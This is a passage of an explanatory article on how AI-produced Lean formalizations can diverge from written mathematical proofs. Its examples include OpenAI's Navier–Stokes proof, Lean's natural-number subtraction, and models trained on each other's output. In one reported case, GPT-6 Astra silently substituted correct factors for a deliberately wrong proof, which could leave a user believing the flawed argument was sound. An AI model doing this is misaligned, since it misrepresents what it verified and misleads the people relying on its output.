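is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, which claimed that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but p(0) is 1. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the argument into Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the proof, but this showed only that the theorem was true. A user might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

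They found mismatches of this kind in the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code prove different bounds by different arguments.

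Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean code does not verify the paper's intermediate steps, so mathematicians who want to understand the solution still have to check the paper separately.

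A mismatch in the theorem itself would be more serious. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a theorem. Someone who overlooks this when translating a claim about differences can produce a valid proof of the wrong claim. Lean cannot detect the mistake because it has no access to what the person meant. On Lean's own public leaderboard for AI systems, software verifies submitted proofs automatically, but new problem statements go through a review before they are accepted.

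A logical inductor does not face this problem because it deals only with formal sentences. It can have false axioms, but it never has to work out what an English sentence means. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case, and that the task is harder in general than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. This is a worst-case result, so a careful reader may still confirm that a particular translation is faithful.

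### From one model to the next

Developers can pass self-correction from one model to another. Tsui tested two Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on 600,000 reasoning examples that included mistakes and corrections. These models' blind spots were on average 84.1 percent smaller than those of the ordinary Llama models used for comparison.

A model's votes can pass on its wrong answers when they are used for training. In one of their remedies for collapse, Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem before training, then used those votes as the answers throughout. Training stayed stable, and the new model did about as well as one trained on its own changing votes. But the procedure had no way to remove the original model's wrong votes from the answer key.

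The self-trust theorem does not cover successive models. A closer parallel is a logical inductor's trust in a program that outputs only theorems. That trust depends on proofs that arrive later. Developers who train a new model on an older model's mathematics need a similar check, but in late November more than half of the main results in OpenAI's collection still had no Lean proof.
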